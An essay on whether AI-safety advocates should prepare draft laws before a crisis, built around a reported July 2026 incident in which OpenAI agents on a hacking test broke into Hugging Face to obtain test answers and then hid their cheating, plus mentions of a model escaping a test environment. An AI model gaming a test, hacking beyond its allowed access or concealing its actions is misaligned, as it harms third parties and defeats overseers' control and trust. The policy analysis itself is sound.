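OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its escaped models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation group METR later told the Senate that OpenAI had started about 10,000 AI agents on a test of hacking skills, and that around 700 of them took part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Those agents broke in to get the answers to the test, and spent days trying to hide their cheating.

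The hack was much closer to what AI safety researchers had predicted than ChatGPT's release had been. It is therefore a useful test of an objection Leicht raised before the hack, in the essay *Against Wake-Up Calls*, that a shock may lead governments to the wrong remedy. In the 1930s, France responded to warnings about Germany by strengthening the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, which German tanks went around in 1940. Leicht thought the first big AI shock might be a deepfake or a wave of job losses, in which case politicians would turn to media experts or unions rather than to the people who had spent years on catastrophic risk.

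Safety researchers had prepared for the kind of crisis that occurred in July, but people still drew conflicting lessons from it. Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligent AI, said companies should stop making models smarter (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted more freely available models. His staff had used a Chinese model to analyse the attack because American models refused requests that resembled hacking (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*). Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher, expected governments to restrict freely available models instead.

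Companies had a response ready within days. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter urging the government not to ban open-weight models. Dozens of firms then formed an alliance to build open-source defensive tools. The legal scholar Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*, argues that self-serving hype about rogue AI steers regulators toward the wrong fixes.

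Proposals for an AI "kill switch" differed over who would control it. By 23 July, House members had unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Its sponsors had probably started earlier, since two days is very little time to write a bill. In September, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana proposed a kill switch that companies would control. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that it seemed the only AI measure with a chance in the near term.

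As with mass shootings, many people used the event to promote a remedy they already preferred. Leicht is therefore right about the danger, but his objection is a reason to prepare more widely. Other groups will promote rival remedies whether or not safety researchers have one, and Leicht himself recommends better preparation and alliances with unions and AI ethics groups.

### Who hears a warning

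Some campaigners object more fundamentally that people take an event as a warning only if it fits an idea of the danger they already have. Soares and others who had called for a slowdown felt that the July hack had proved them right. Senators were more divided. At a hearing on 30 September, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, called such incidents "our warning shots". Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, worried that China would not slow down if America did. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China's government, which censors its internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

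*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, describes several earlier incidents that drew much less notice. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model Claude to automate 80–90% of the work in successful attacks. An attacker then used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. Mythos had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages, but Anthropic described this deep inside a 244-page document. The essay suggests that the July incident drew more attention partly because the companies themselves stressed its importance.

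The objection is too strong, though. On 3 August, fifteen Republican state attorneys general, a group with little background in AI safety, called the hack "unprecedented and alarming" and ordered OpenAI to preserve its records. Senators from both parties also demanded information (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Leicht had predicted that near-misses would rarely make national headlines, but this one led to a Senate hearing even though it did limited damage.

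AI risk drew attention more easily than agreement. Gold and Wu (2026) found in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that lawmakers still disagreed widely in mid-September. This suggests that earlier persuasion has more effect on which remedy people accept after a shock than on whether they notice the shock.

### Blame, speed and old drafts

Leicht also worries that nobody will know in time that AI was responsible. A cyberattack planned with AI can look like the work of a skilled gang, and investigators may take years to trace a pathogen. By then the public has lost interest, and governments have tightened security at power stations or hospitals but done nothing about AI models.

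The July hack shows how much can depend on a company admitting its role. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) notes that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models had attacked it. It announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI came forward five days later. A criminal using a downloaded model would not have come forward. Andy Kim, a Democrat on the Senate panel, feared that companies never report many such incidents. Chatham House proposes that allied governments investigate together and announce their findings jointly. This would help if they could do it within weeks, but most investigations of serious attacks take longer.

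Another objection, in Leicht's version, is that the first shock may fix everyone's position, so a later and more relevant one would change little. Events in 2026 suggest otherwise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, told Kahn and Forlini that the July hack might not have prompted regulation on its own, but that it came only months after Mythos had alarmed policymakers.

A more worrying possibility is that AI will advance so quickly that the first large accident is a catastrophe. No historical case can test this, but Hobbhahn told senators that companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. If the first large accident is a catastrophe, waiting for a crisis is useless. A prepared draft could still be worth having, because legislatures sometimes act without a shock, as California did in 2025.

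Prepared text also goes out of date. The Chernobyl treaties drew on guidelines that were only one or two years old, and nuclear technology had barely changed in that time. The European Commission's AI bill of April 2021 had a serious gap within months because it ignored general-purpose models. Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute, pointed out after the July hack that most AI regulation does not cover what companies do with models internally, which is where the hack started. Chatham House recommends keeping a treaty's basic structure fixed and making the details easy to amend. Someone still has to keep revising those details, possibly for years, with no sign that anyone will use them.

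Finally, some campaigners find it callous to look forward to a disaster because it would help their cause. Wilkinson and colleagues insist that they do not want a crisis, and a town can buy a fire engine without hoping for a fire. The objection is stronger when it concerns incentives. A group that expects accidents to increase its influence may be tempted to exaggerate small ones or do less to prevent large ones. Outsiders can check for this by watching whether the group corrects alarming stories that turn out to be false and supports precautions that would make the crisis it is preparing for less likely.

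### Dividing ten people between drafting and persuasion

Most of these objections affect how a group should divide its time rather than whether it should prepare at all. An example with invented numbers shows what the right division depends on. Suppose a group with ten staff wants one law passed. Some staff draft the law and keep it up to date, and the rest persuade officials. Assume that if no crisis comes, only persuasion helps, and each persuader adds 2 percentage points to the chance of adoption.

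Now suppose that in a crisis, drafting and persuasion multiply each other's effect, because a draft is useless if nobody trusts it and a convinced minister still needs a draft to sign. The chance of adoption is then the number of drafters times the number of persuaders times 2.4 percentage points. Five of each gives 5 × 5 × 2.4, or 60%, while ten drafters and no persuaders gives zero.

Alternatively, either a draft or persuasion may be enough by itself. Officials in a hurry may take a stranger's draft, or convinced officials may write their own. If each drafter adds 6 percentage points to the chance that the draft succeeds by itself, and each persuader adds 4 points to the chance that persuasion does, five of each give chances of 30% and 20%. At least one succeeds 44% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44). Ten drafters would do better, at 60%, because a mixed team sometimes succeeds both ways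 when one would have been enough.

The group does not know whether a crisis will come, so it has to weigh both possibilities. With a 20% chance of a crisis and three drafters, for example, the multiplying version gives 0.2 × (3 × 7 × 2.4) + 0.8 × (7 × 2), or about 21%, and no other split does better. The table shows the best split for four levels of risk.

| Chance of a crisis | Best team if the two multiply | Chance of adoption | Best team if either suffices | Chance of adoption |
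|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 drafter, 9 persuaders | 18% | 10 persuaders | 22% |
| 20% | 3 drafters, 7 persuaders | 21% | 10 persuaders | 24% |
| 50% | 5 of each | 35% | All drafters or all persuaders | 30% |
| 80% | 5 of each | 50% | 10 drafters | 48% |

If the effects of the two multiply, the group should add drafters gradually as a crisis becomes more likely, but never beyond half the team. If either is enough alone, the whole team should work on one, switching to drafting once a crisis is more likely than not. The exact figures are not meaningful, since different assumptions would move the switching point. The difference between dividing the team and specialising matters more, because two groups that agree about the risk could sensibly choose opposite plans. The proposed experiment with state legislators would help show which pattern holds.

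The best division of work also depends on timing. Suppose that a draft loses half its value every year unless someone rewrites it, while persuasion lasts (a generous assumption, because officials change jobs). Suppose also that the benefit is the product of usable drafting and persuasion, and that a group of ten somehow knows a crisis will come at the end of the fifth year. Its best plan is to have everyone persuade for three years and then draft for two. The first year of drafting loses half its value by the time of the crisis, which leaves 15 staff-years of usable drafting and 30 of persuasion, for a product of 450. Keeping five people on each task throughout would leave 9.7 and 25, for a product of 242.

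But the plan to leave drafting until last fails completely if the crisis comes in the first three years, because the group will have written nothing. The evenly divided team would have something to offer from the first year.

If either drafting or persuasion is enough on its own, drafting is the better choice when a crisis comes early, and persuasion is better when it comes late. After one year, a team of ten full-time drafters and a team of ten full-time persuaders have each done 10 staff-years of usable work. After five years, the drafters have only about 19 because most of their text is out of date, while the persuaders have 50. If only value in a crisis counts, and a staff-year of drafting is worth 1.5 times a staff-year of persuasion, drafting is ahead for the first two years and persuasion is ahead from the third.

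Nobody can predict five years ahead when an AI crisis will happen. A group that thinks preparing proposals and persuading elites each makes the other more effective therefore has reason to keep a few people revising its drafts every year, even though much of what they write will never be used.
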